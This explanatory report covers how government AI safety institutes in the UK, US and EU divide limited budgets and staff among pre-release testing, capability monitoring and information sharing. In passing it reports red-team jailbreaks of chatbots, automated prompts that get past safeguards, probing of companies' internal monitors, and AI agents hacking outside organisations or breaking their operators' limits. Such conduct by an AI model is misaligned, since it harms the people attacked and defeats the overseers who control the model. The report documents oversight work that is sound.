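# How government AI safety institutes divide limited resources among testing, monitoring and information sharing

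## What the institutes are and what they must choose between

An AI safety institute is a government body that studies and tests advanced AI for risks to public safety and national security, whatever its official name. It focuses mostly on frontier models, the general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable ones at the time. The first governments to create an institute were the United Kingdom and the United States, both in November 2023, and about ten governments now have one. The institutes are small compared with the companies whose models they examine, and most have no legal power over those companies. Each therefore has to divide its effort among testing models before release, tracking what released models can do, and sharing findings with people who can use them.

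### Origins

The UK institute grew out of a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled them saying that AI's abilities were accelerating at a pace "surprising even to them", according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted in The Star. He announced the institute that November at a summit of world leaders on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Now called the AI Security Institute, it is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It describes itself as built "like a startup in the government", and it hired from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, universities and the signals intelligence agency GCHQ.

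The United States placed its institute in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and voluntary standards. This suited the arrangement at the time, in which leading companies had voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with the institute.

The Star lists similar institutes in Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore, and describes the British one as a template. The British institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, travelled to Australia in 2025 to meet government leaders, and Australia opened its own center the next year. South Korea, the UK, the US, Japan and the EU take part in an international network on methods of measuring advanced AI. The EU's member of that network, the European Commission's AI Office, is a regulator, unlike the institutes, and testing models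 is one of its several legal duties.

### What the changes of name meant

Both founding institutes have changed their names. In February 2025 the British government replaced "Safety" with "Security". The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* lists what the new word covers: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, criminal misuse, and autonomous systems that escape control. The Home Office, law enforcement and national security partners help the institute map how offenders might use a model. The institute prioritises risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, that the most advanced capabilities make worse, and that a government-backed organisation is best placed to address. Its agenda still includes broader social questions, including the manipulation of people by AI and the strain on society as AI spreads.

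The United States went further in June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining that "censorship and regulations" had been passed off as national security. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* still assigns the center to test models for national security risks, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The center also assesses adversaries' AI for backdoors and foreign influence, follows the state of international competition, and argues abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. Some of this work overlaps with safety testing, but the diplomacy abroad is separate work for the same small staff. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation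 nonetheless read the remit favourably, and its president, Brad Carson, said lawmakers' task was to give the center enough resources and authority.

In autumn 2026 the center became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Little but the vocabulary seems to have changed, since the mandate in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats the 2025 text almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". Terrill (2026), in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*, reports that the federal government as a whole has replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Lawler (2026), in *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding*, describes the label as part of an effort to shift the public narrative.

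The way the center operates has changed more than its mandate. In November 2026 two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the center's officials to report informally to one of its offices. The story, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), also says that the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Critics feared that findings would be softened to suit the industry, while others thought that closeness to the president might bring the center prominence and money. Still, NIST lists several items under the center's newest name, including a draft on how to measure the extra ability that AI gives a person, which is open for public comment until February 2027.

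### Testing, monitoring and sharing

Pre-deployment testing means examining a model before its public release, normally with access granted by the developer. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Mythos but kept it from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. The UK institute received access and released its findings six days after the announcement, and security experts cited them widely. One of the institute's tests is a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours. That spring the institute found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could finish it much faster.

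Continuous capability monitoring is repeated measurement of released models, their use and their trends, to see where the field stands and how fast it is moving. For example, on 30 October 2026 Japan's institute, within the country's Information-technology Promotion Agency, published an assessment of how well GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, can write attack code. GLM-5.3 is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its parameters, so Z.ai cannot undo the release. Its ability to write attack code was more than twice that of its predecessor, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The US center has also assessed GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, as well as successive models from another Chinese company, DeepSeek.

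Information sharing is the movement of findings, methods and incident reports among institutes, developers, other agencies and the public. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, defines it more narrowly as an ongoing exchange in several directions. It treats incident reporting separately, as a formal notification to a designated authority. The distinction matters when drafting a legal duty, but both activities take time from the same people, so they belong together in an account of how an institute spends its effort. The UK institute's red team, which simulates attacks on AI systems, shares its findings with the companies whose systems it tests, and they try to fix the faults and report back. In one case, the team took about six hours to get OpenAI's newest chatbot to give hacking tips.

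In practice these activities overlap. The UK institute runs many of its tests both before and after release, so one set of tasks can serve two purposes. For its work on crime, it wrote requests for technical help with offences such as embezzlement, reworded them into a much larger set, and put them to various models. A language model then graded each answer as substantial, unsubstantial or a refusal. The results can be used to warn a developer about an unreleased model or, if gathered from many released models, to show how readily models on the market give such help.

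Each activity also depends on the others. An institute that does not follow the field cannot easily tell which models deserve weeks of expert time, so it will tend to test whichever ones developers offer. Monitoring, in turn, depends on earlier tests. A finding like the doubling between two GLM models requires someone to have measured the earlier model on comparable tasks. In-depth tests also help check the results of quick ones. The UK institute found that its quick automated tests often fail to show the most a model can do, and that cyber and AI specialists probing the model by hand come closer to what a sophisticated attacker would get out of it. A monitoring programme that used only quick tests could therefore report a steady trend but get the level of capability wrong.

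None of this reduces risk until the results reach someone who can act on them, and who that is depends on the model. For a closed model, which the company runs on its own servers, it is first the developer, who can strengthen refusals and filters or hold back the release. Once an open-weight model is out, the developer can do little, so the results need to reach the people who defend networks, plan policing or screen orders for dangerous materials. The UK institute's stated routes to impact reflect this. It briefs policymakers and national security partners, works with other governments to turn findings into standards, and acts as a technical partner to the companies.

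### What the institutes can compel

The UK institute has no regulatory power, so it cannot demand a model or block a release. Under its mandate, the US center works through voluntary agreements with developers. In September 2026 President Trump asked leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, and by early November his administration had not said how it would monitor them.

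Because the institutes work by consent, companies decide how much access they get. The UK institute was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive Mythos for safety testing, so institutes in other countries had to rely on what the British, the Americans and Anthropic chose to share. It is less clear how much the UK institute knows about how models are made. The institute claims "privileged access" to companies' development approaches, but The Star reports that its researchers receive no information about how top models are trained and created. Both could be true if companies discuss their safety methods but keep their training data and procedures to themselves.

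The AI Office has the powers that the institutes lack, at least on paper. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the parts of the EU's AI Act that bind providers of general-purpose models. WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's bulletin, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes powers designed to be used in sequence. The office can demand documents, evaluate the model itself (with access to source code if necessary), and require corrective measures, up to withdrawal of the model from the market.

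Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the office may evaluate a model only after consulting the AI Board, on which the member states sit. The evaluation must either check compliance, where the documents the office has obtained are insufficient, or investigate a systemic risk (roughly, a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models). A risk investigation typically follows an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping "before they are placed on the market". On its face, then, the office can compel access to a model only once it is on the market, while the UK institute, which cannot compel access, may be invited to examine it weeks earlier.

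That gap is already a practical problem. In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked outside organisations, and the Commission opened an inquiry. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act even covers models that escape from a testing environment.

So far the office has used only the weakest of its powers, requesting information. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the number of incidents, their effects in the EU and the changes the companies had made since. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, also reports an open letter from civil society groups, researchers and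 two members of the European Parliament urging the EU to follow its requests with evaluations, fines and removals from the market. This suggests that the office had not yet taken those steps.

The AI Office's legal powers also come with duties that limit its freedom to choose. The UK institute can drop a line of research when the risk looks small, but the AI Office has to supervise technical documentation, copyright policies and public summaries of training data. It also enforces transparency rules and bans on harmful practices for some AI systems, and runs channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on others' models, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The first round of requests reflected these duties. It covered cybersecurity and safety, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs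 d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* also describes a very large number of requests about copyright. The unit responsible for evaluation had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

### Why money does not settle the choice

Even an institute with a large budget may have to choose among testing, monitoring and information sharing. It mainly needs people, secure computing, access to models and time before release, and it can buy some of these much faster than others.

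Skilled staff are probably the hardest resource to secure with more money. Below the senior leadership, staff at the UK institute can earn up to £145,000 a year, and many of them turned down pay packages worth millions at AI companies. If the pay ceiling stays the same, a bigger budget creates more posts but doesn't make them more attractive. Industry experience can also bring conflicts of interest. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, sold his stake in Anthropic after he joined, before its value rose enormously. The US center has had the more basic problem of keeping a director. One was out within days of being hired in April 2026, and the replacement resigned after a few months. Extra funding does little for an institute until it has a director who stays long enough to use it.

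Computing is easier to buy, but not at short notice or from just anywhere. Tests of an unreleased model, or of its knowledge of pathogens, need machines that won't leak the questions or the answers. The UK institute receives £66 million a year and has priority access to a public computing programme worth more than £1.5 billion, which it could not have bought from its own budget. The US center leads unclassified evaluations and coordinates with the defence and energy departments and the intelligence agencies on methods and further tests.

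Developers decide who can test their models and when to launch them, so they mostly control how much access and time an institute gets. An institute that has a model for only a few days must drop other work or test less thoroughly. While its specialists are testing that model, they can't test other companies' models.

Institutes can download open-weight models without the developer's permission. Japan's institute, for example, needed no agreement with Z.ai to assess GLM-5.3. An institute with skilled staff but no working relationship with the leading developers can therefore still do useful monitoring, and may gain more from it than from waiting for developers to offer access for testing. But the models it measures will always be ones already available to everyone, including attackers.

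## What each activity costs

The UK and US governments mostly report their institutes' budgets as single totals, so the cost of each activity has to come from other sources. For the US center, two outside organisations have published estimates, and NIST has published a budget request detailed enough to break down. All three wanted the center to have more money, so their totals may be too high. Their unit costs and proportions are probably more reliable.

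### Budgets and staff

| Body | Money | Date | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute | £66 million a year | 2026 | more than 100 technical staff |
| US center | $10 million appropriated, or about $15 million with half of a two-year loan | fiscal year 2026 | less than a third of the UK institute's |
| Canada's institute | CA$50 million over five years | announced in 2024 | |
| EU AI Office | part of the European Commission's budget | August 2026 | 36 in the unit responsible for evaluation |

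The British £66 million doesn't cover everything the AI Security Institute uses. The institute lists its priority access to public supercomputers separately. It also lists more than £15 million in grants for outside researchers, but it's unclear whether the grants come out of the £66 million or how many years they cover.

Congress set the American figure as a ceiling, so NIST could have given the center less. The agreement for fiscal year 2026 (October 2025 to September 2026), as quoted by Federal Budget IQ, gives NIST "no less than $55,000,000" for AI research and measurement, with "up to $10,000,000" for work through the center. Some of NIST's remaining AI money pays for similar work, though. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that wants a larger center, notes that much of the center's remit now overlaps with the AI portfolio of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory.

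Canada's funding averages CA$10 million a year, which is less than the US center's appropriation when converted to US dollars. The AI Office also has many regulatory duties, so the headcount of its evaluation unit is a better guide than any budget to the resources it devotes to evaluation.

### Six times or eight times

In July 2026, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put the UK institute's funding at almost six times the US center's. In November, ABC News put the US budget at about one-eighth of the British one. Both ratios are sound, but they use different figures for the US budget. At $1.30 to the pound, the UK institute's £66 million is about $86 million, which is 5.7 times $15 million and 8.6 times $10 million.

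The $5 million difference comes from a loan. The Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading government technology, lent the center $10 million over fiscal years 2025 and 2026. Transformer and IFP add half of it to the 2026 appropriation, while ABC News counts the appropriation alone. The loan covered only those two years, and fiscal year 2026 ended on 30 September, so a ratio of six was fair in July but eight was closer by November, unless the center still had some of the loan left to spend.

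*A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a Federation of American Scientists memo that proposes a much larger US center, gives an older ratio of one-tenth. It compares the existing center's $10 million in mid-2025 with £100 million for the UK institute. But the £100 million was the UK institute's initial funding, not a yearly budget, so this ratio is best left aside.

### Pricing the work line by line

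IFP published the more detailed of the two outside estimates in May 2026. It took the tasks that the Trump administration had given the center in the AI Action Plan of July 2025 and in Lutnick's announcement, sorted them into four lines of work, and estimated how many people each line would need. For these estimates, it spoke with members of leading evaluation organisations and compared its numbers with staffing at similar bodies, including the UK institute.

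IFP estimates that a technical post costs about $350,000 a year. The salary is $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington, and IFP multiplies it by 1.8 to cover benefits and NIST's other internal costs. Dividing each budget line by $350,000 gives the approximate number of posts it covers.

| Line of work | Cost per year | Posts | Share of the $52 million subtotal |
|---|---|---|---|
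| Bringing AI expertise into government | $3.5 million | 10 | 7% |
| Building evaluations and standards | $24.6 million | 70 | 47% |
| Monitoring the field and running evaluations | $13.7 million | 39 | 26% |
| Distributing findings, shaping international standards and working with industry | $10.2 million | 29 | 20% |

Almost half the subtotal goes to building tests and standards, before anyone tests a new model. The tests have to show, for example, whether a model gives meaningful help with a biological weapon or whether a foreign model contains a backdoor. The standards cover areas such as secure government data centers and incident response.

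IFP deliberately kept this line low, so the 47 percent is closer to a minimum than a generous allowance. It expects other agencies to supply much of the expertise on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and it assigns few people to tests of general ability because companies already do those well. It also says that work on backdoors and resistance to attack could use many more staff before returns diminished, since nobody yet knows how to test for them properly.

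The third line combines testing and monitoring, which makes it hard to use for dividing a budget. It covers running evaluations on new models (including closed models where the developer has agreed), tracking how other countries use AI, and working with the intelligence agencies. Monitoring alone must cost less than $13.7 million a year, but that figure excludes the cost of building the tests, which monitoring needs as much as pre-deployment testing does.

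Running an evaluation is also labour-intensive. Staff try different tools and set-ups to find the ones that bring out a model's full ability. They then read through hundreds of pages of the model's written reasoning to check whether it solved a problem or merely tried every possibility, and whether a failure came from a flawed question. This is why IFP puts 39 people on running evaluations.

The fourth line also covers more than information sharing, including representing American interests in standards bodies and coordinating with companies on research and security. Sharing findings would take only part of the $10.2 million, so 20 percent is an upper limit for that activity in IFP's plan.

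IFP reaches a total of "up to $84M" by adding support staff, overheads, contracts and computing. It allows one support post for every six to ten technical ones, which means 15 to 25 more people. It adds 10 percent to salaries for other overheads, then 10 percent for contracts and grants and 8 percent for computing. Applying these rates in that order to the $52 million gives $74 million to $79 million, at least $5 million less than IFP's total. The gap is too small to change the rough size of the budget. At these rates, computing costs only about $5 million a year, although the cost of a single test varies enormously with how long the model is allowed to work.

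IFP's $84 million figure is very close to the UK institute's £66 million. IFP presents this as a sign that its figure is reasonable, but the two are close partly because IFP used the UK institute to check its proposed staffing. The similarity shows that IFP is proposing an American body roughly the size of the British one, but it isn't independent evidence that the work costs that much.

IFP also priced a limited version of the center at $26 million a year, protecting core testing and taking much of the saving from frequent monitoring and information sharing. The center would still run its core tests on new American and foreign models, covering weapons, cyberattacks, backdoors and Chinese propaganda, and would do basic research on foreign use of AI. But it would test less often and with a narrower set of tests. It would hold only two outside meetings a year, have little influence on what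 the intelligence agencies collect, and play almost no part in a proposed center through which banks, utilities and other infrastructure companies would warn each other of AI-enabled attacks.

### Fixed and running costs

A Federation of American Scientists memo proposes an institute with 80 to 150 technical staff. It puts the cost at $155 million to $275 million to set up the institute and $67 million to $155 million a year to run it. Setting it up would cost about as much as running it for two years, whether we compare the low figures or the high ones.

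Unlike IFP's center, the proposed center would also advise the president directly in an emergency and fund basic research on controlling AI systems. This helps explain why its running cost is $0.8 million to $1 million per technical employee, compared with less than $0.6 million in IFP's plan. The UK institute's budget is at most £660,000 (about $860,000) per technical employee, though that budget also covers work other than testing.

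A secure computing facility is the hardest part of the set-up to rush. Some tests need a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and an institute that holds the weights of an unreleased model becomes a target for foreign intelligence services. Other tests use secret information, for instance about nuclear weapons design. The memo therefore recommends a facility that is cut off from outside networks and can withstand attacks by states, with less sensitive tests running on computers at the Energy Department's national laboratories. It cites an estimate that the facility would need only 128 to 512 advanced chips, compared with the 16,000 Meta used to train one of its Llama models. The security takes time to research and build, and the memo warns that without it the center could not host model weights at an acceptable risk.

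Security costs fall mainly on pre-deployment testing. An institute that monitors open-weight models has no weights to protect, though it may still have to protect its test questions, particularly those about weapons. Information sharing requires much less equipment, and most of its cost is staff who understand the findings well enough to explain them and know whom to contact.

The first set of tests is also a fixed cost. IFP argues that a finished set can run "for many years" before it needs major updates, so an institute could hire engineers early to build the tests and later have them run the tests instead. This seems optimistic for the most important tests. Models could already finish the UK institute's simulated network attack in spring 2026. When several models can finish a test, an institute learns little from it about which of them is more dangerous, or how far the next model has advanced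 beyond them. The software and computing environment around a test may last for years, but an institute should expect to keep paying for harder tasks.

Such fixed costs make small budgets hard to divide evenly. Once an institute has built a set of cyber tests, running them on another model takes staff time and computing, but covering another risk means finding new specialists and building new tests. An institute with $10 million can therefore extend its existing tests to more models fairly cheaply, but if it sets up a small team for every risk area, it may end up with several unfinished sets of tests.

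Even so, the center can do useful work with less than $26 million. The Federation of American Scientists credits it with consistently rigorous evaluations on about $10 million a year, and Transformer describes the center's technical talent as some of the strongest in Washington. IFP's limited version is a minimum for contributing meaningfully to the AI Action Plan, which covers much more than testing.

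### Pay and hiring

A larger budget doesn't raise pay ceilings, which are similar in the two countries. The maximum is £145,000 (roughly $190,000) at the UK institute and $195,200 on the ordinary American scale. Pay ceilings therefore can't explain why the UK institute has more than three times the staff of the American one. The UK institute has had money for more posts, and its leadership and standing in government have been steadier.

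NIST plans to pay even lower salaries. Its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* lists either $143,913 or $169,279 for the new AI scientists, evaluation specialists and experts in offensive hacking, compared with the $195,200 that IFP uses for an average technical post. IFP warns that even its own rate is too low for senior researchers and team leaders, and recommends special federal hiring categories that allow higher pay. If the center could fill its posts at NIST's salaries, the $52 million in IFP's four lines would pay for around 170 to 200 people instead of nearly 150, but those salaries may not attract people with the right skills.

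Hiring also takes time that an annual budget doesn't show. NIST asks for 34 new posts in fiscal year 2027 but expects only 25 person-years of work from them, because it assumes the posts will be unfilled for a quarter of the time. The Federation of American Scientists expects recruitment of its 80 to 150 technical staff to run into the second year, with full capacity only after 18 months. A sudden increase in funding may therefore go first to contractors, equipment and grants, even if the institute would rather hire staff.

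Politics has also made hiring harder. In April 2026 the White House removed the center's director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher. Transformer reports that people attributed the removal partly to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic. The leading companies employ many of the people best able to test frontier models, so a center that can't safely recruit from one of them has fewer candidates, whatever salary it offers.

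The center can get around some of these limits by borrowing staff from other federal agencies, or by taking people on temporary assignment from universities and other outside employers. IFP regards staff loans as a stopgap that would not sustain even its limited version of the center. The proposed EPIC Act would create a foundation to support NIST with private money, including for fellowships. The foundation could help with recruitment, but money from AI companies would raise a conflict of interest much like the one that arises when their former employees join the center.

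### What the administration asked for and what Congress has done

For fiscal year 2027, the administration requested $27 million for the center, an increase of $16 million over its existing base of $11 million. (Slides that NIST (2026) presented in June give the total as $28 million.) The requested amount is almost the same as the cost of IFP's limited center. The request came before the release of Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, two models that IFP says marked a jump in the ability to carry out large cyberattacks without human help.

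In its submission, NIST splits the increase between rapid testing of American and foreign systems ($11 million) and research and published evaluations of frontier models ($5 million). Like IFP, NIST does not price monitoring separately, since its rapid testing could cover models before and after release.

A second breakdown lists what the money would buy. Pay and benefits for the new staff would cost $5.1 million, less than a third of the increase. Research contracts and other outside services would cost $5.7 million, equipment with its maintenance and supplies $2.4 million, and communications and utilities $1.9 million. Most of the rest would go to grants. IFP's plan relies far more on the center's own employees, with only a small share for contractors. Contractors can start sooner, but when their contract ends, the center may lose their knowledge of how to test a model.

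NIST also set a target for the increase. With the extra money, the center would publish eight reports on rapid tests of frontier models in 2027 instead of four, and by 2029 twelve instead of five. In the first year, $16 million would pay for four additional reports, along with research and tests that never appear in one. According to Transformer, the administration had stopped the center's publications in June, which makes a count of published reports a strange target.

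The House of Representatives would give the center less than the administration requested. In its report on the 2027 spending bill, the House Appropriations Committee (2026) provides "up to $15,000,000", part of which must pay for a grant program on the security and location of AI chips. At most, this would match the $15 million that the center had in 2026 with the loan, and it would add a task. According to NIST's slides, the House would give the agency's laboratory programs $725 million of the $729 million requested, while the center would get little more than half of its request, so general austerity doesn't explain the center's low figure.

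A separate bill would put the center into law and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. An authorisation sets how much Congress may later provide through a spending bill. The House science committee approved the measure unanimously in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called $20 million "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it, saying that nobody could yet know exactly how much the center needed. Transformer attributes the $20 million figure to House rules, which kept the committee from exceeding a ceiling set by the appropriators.

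The bill also caps the number of "critical technical experts" the center may hire. Obernolte proposed removing the cap but withdrew that amendment too. If both provisions survive, the center might be unable to hire all the specialists it could pay for, even if a later Congress raised its budget.

IFP lists several sources of funding that would not need a new appropriation. NIST's leadership could shift money within its main research account, about 70 percent of which IFP considers flexible. The Commerce Department also has a fund for one-time expenses, typically worth tens of millions of dollars a year. This fund would suit fixed costs such as secure computing or a first set of tests, but it would be a poor way to pay permanent staff, whose salaries recur every year.

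The Senate Appropriations Committee released its 2027 bills on 12 November 2026. Its bill summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST as a whole but gives no figure for the center. The two chambers still have to agree on a final amount. Meanwhile, a stopgap law funds the government until 11 December 2026, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. Stopgap laws normally continue the previous year's rate of funding, which for the center is about $10 million a year. The loan that raised this to $15 million covered only years that have now ended.

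## Choosing which models to test and when

Companies release more models than any institute can examine. In *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024), the UK institute (AISI) said it could not evaluate every released model. It had about two dozen researchers then and has since grown several times larger, but a single developer may release several models within a few months, and each can change after release. An institute therefore needs a rule for choosing models and must decide at what stage a test would be most useful.

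### How the institutes choose

The UK institute has mainly tested models that it expected to match or beat the best existing ones in general ability, as it explained in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024). These models are the most likely to give people dangerous help that no earlier model could. Because the institute has to choose models before testing them, it has estimated their ability from training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model. More compute tends to produce a more capable model, a pattern that researchers describe with "scaling laws", and the developer knows roughly how much it is using long before release.

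The institute also considers how many people will have access to a model. If a company gives a model only to a few partners, fewer people can misuse it than if anyone can sign up or download it. This can conflict with the first rule, since a company may keep its strongest model private and release a weaker one to everyone.

The institute also chooses which risks to test each model for. It considers how severe a risk is, whether other testers already cover it, and whether the government understands it better than companies do. Intelligence agencies, for example, may know which steps in an attack real attackers find hardest, and an institute that works with them can build its tests around those steps.

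In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, 2026). It didn't disclose the document, the test metrics or the date when companies would start using it (Wang, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, 2026). The framework was still secret in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026), so outsiders can't tell whether the government uses a compute threshold, asks developers which models are strongest, or decides case by case.

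### What the rules miss

The UK institute acknowledged in 2024 that training compute was an imperfect guide and that relying on it could miss dangerous systems. Developers keep finding ways to train more capable models with the same compute. A model's performance also depends on how much compute it is allowed to use while working on a task, which training compute doesn't measure.

Specialised biological models are the clearest gap. A model that designs proteins may need far less training compute than a leading chatbot, and it has little general ability, so neither rule would pick it out. The institute's 2024 criteria included narrow models that could cause harm in one field, and the institute has since studied some. In October 2026, AISI published a test of open-weight protein models whose developers had left dangerous material out of the training data. Leaving it out made the models less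 dangerous with little damage to their other abilities, but further training by a user might restore what was missing.

On the same day, the institute published a study of whether leading coding agents could rebuild biological AI tools from limited published information. Some developers give such tools only to approved users, but this restriction offers little protection if an ordinary coding agent can recreate them. A general-purpose model might then need testing for its ability to build a dangerous biological tool, even if it is weak in biology itself.

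If institutes test only models that match the best, they can also miss open-weight models, which usually trail the leading closed models by some months. In July 2026, for example, the UK and US bodies jointly tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found it behind the leading closed American models in cyber ability. It could still have been dangerous, because an equally capable closed model released months earlier may have been safe only because its developer could refuse requests and ban users. Neither protection is secure once people can run such a model on their own machines.

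An absolute threshold suits open-weight and biological models better than a comparison with the best existing model. The UK institute began work on such thresholds in 2024, aiming to identify specific abilities that could lead to severe harm and to define in advance which test results would show that a model had them. An institute could then select any model that might cross a threshold, regardless of how it ranks against other models.

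Choosing models by risk area misses harms outside the chosen areas, which may come from models well behind the frontier. *Safety first?* (2024), a critique by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, gives the example of voice-cloning systems, which were already enabling widespread fraud. A national security institute may reasonably leave these systems to other regulators, but another body then has to test them.

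A model can become more capable after an institute has tested it. The developer may connect it to web search or other software, let it read longer documents, or allow customers to train it further. Outsiders can build better scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools and work in steps. *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, techUK's summary of the institute's findings, notes that better access to tools consistently raised scores on cyber tests.

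Safeguards can weaken in the same way. In February 2026 the UK institute introduced an automated method of finding prompts that get past the defences of the best-protected systems. A model that had resisted every known attack in January might have failed in February, even though its developer had changed nothing. The institute had already proposed in 2024 that new tests follow major updates and outside advances of this kind.

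### What a test can change at each stage

During training, a developer can still change what the model learns. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data, as with the protein models, is only possible at this stage. The UK institute has suggested running general ability tests on unfinished models and examining a model more closely once it passes the previous best. But further training may make the results out of date before anyone uses the model.

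Developers have started to take this stage more seriously. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful actions. OpenAI wants this documentation to grow into a "safety case", an evidence-based argument of the kind used in aviation, but regards that as a distant goal. If developers write such documents, an institute could review them during training and save most of its own tests for the finished model.

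The next opportunity to test a model comes before the company's own staff start using it. They may give it access to internal code and computers well before the public sees it. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks are now emerging during development. Unlike a test just before public release, a test at this point can still change what the model has permission to do, how the company monitors it, or whether staff use it at all.

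*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a think tank, proposes a more demanding approach in which outside evaluators work inside each company continuously, with access similar to an employee's and detailed reports at least every quarter. They would examine how the company monitors its AI agents, what it allows the agents to do, and whether the models behave as intended. This would cover risks that an outsider can't see through a public interface, but it would occupy skilled people at every company all year. The UK institute has tried something narrower, attacking companies' internal monitoring systems to find weaknesses.

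The US government has set out a cheaper way to learn about internal problems than placing its own testers inside companies. In October 2026 the US center, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), which lists ten voluntary practices for AI developers. It covers cases in which an AI agent breaks its operator's limits without being told to, and one of the practices is to notify the government. The drawback is that the government finds out only after something has gone wrong.

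Testing a model before public release can still change its safeguards, who gets access and the release date. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (2026) notes that such tests also help developers improve their safeguards later. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, for instance, the UK institute found more than a dozen weaknesses that could have helped users develop biological weapons. OpenAI fixed them all before release, according to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* (2026).

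Governments can also influence who gets a model first. The Trump administration asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC story republished by ChinaTechNews. During a restricted release, an institute can continue its deeper tests while only a few organisations have the model.

Access to models before release is valuable, but an institute can lose it suddenly. In September 2026 a White House office asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK institute until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reported an official as saying the aim was to secure American systems first. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that Anthropic withheld its Mythos 5.1 model,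 the second time in a month it had declined to submit a model.

The administration dropped the request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026), Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days and argue that the institute can no longer count on early access. They want it to do more work that doesn't depend on early access, including supporting British testing firms and researching how to verify what AI agents do. This would make the institute less vulnerable to another interruption, but it wouldn't replace the chance to find faults like those in GPT-5 before the public could exploit them.

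A company that runs its model on its own servers can still add filters, remove a tool, ban users or withdraw the model after release. An open-weight release can't be undone, so testing the model after release is useful mainly to defenders.

When an institute can't test every model in time, it should give priority to open-weight models that it can see before release. If it can't get early access to one, it can't influence the release and has less reason to test that model before an unreleased closed one. It may still need to test the open-weight model quickly if defenders have to prepare.

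### Three tiers of testing

In 2024 the UK institute described a pilot that used quick, automated tests to choose which models needed slower ones. The slower tests take more expert time and include red-teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from a model or break its safeguards.

| Tier | What the testers do | When they do it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: light | Run automated questions and tasks across many risk areas | As a first check | A few days for the tests; one to two weeks with quality checks and a report |
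| 2: standard | Adapt prompts and tools to the model by hand, devise new attacks and do some expert red-teaming | When tier 1 suggests a relevant advance over the previous best | One to two weeks |
| 3: elevated | Carry out full expert red-teaming and sometimes studies with human participants | After a large jump in ability or a worrying result in tier 2 | Several weeks |

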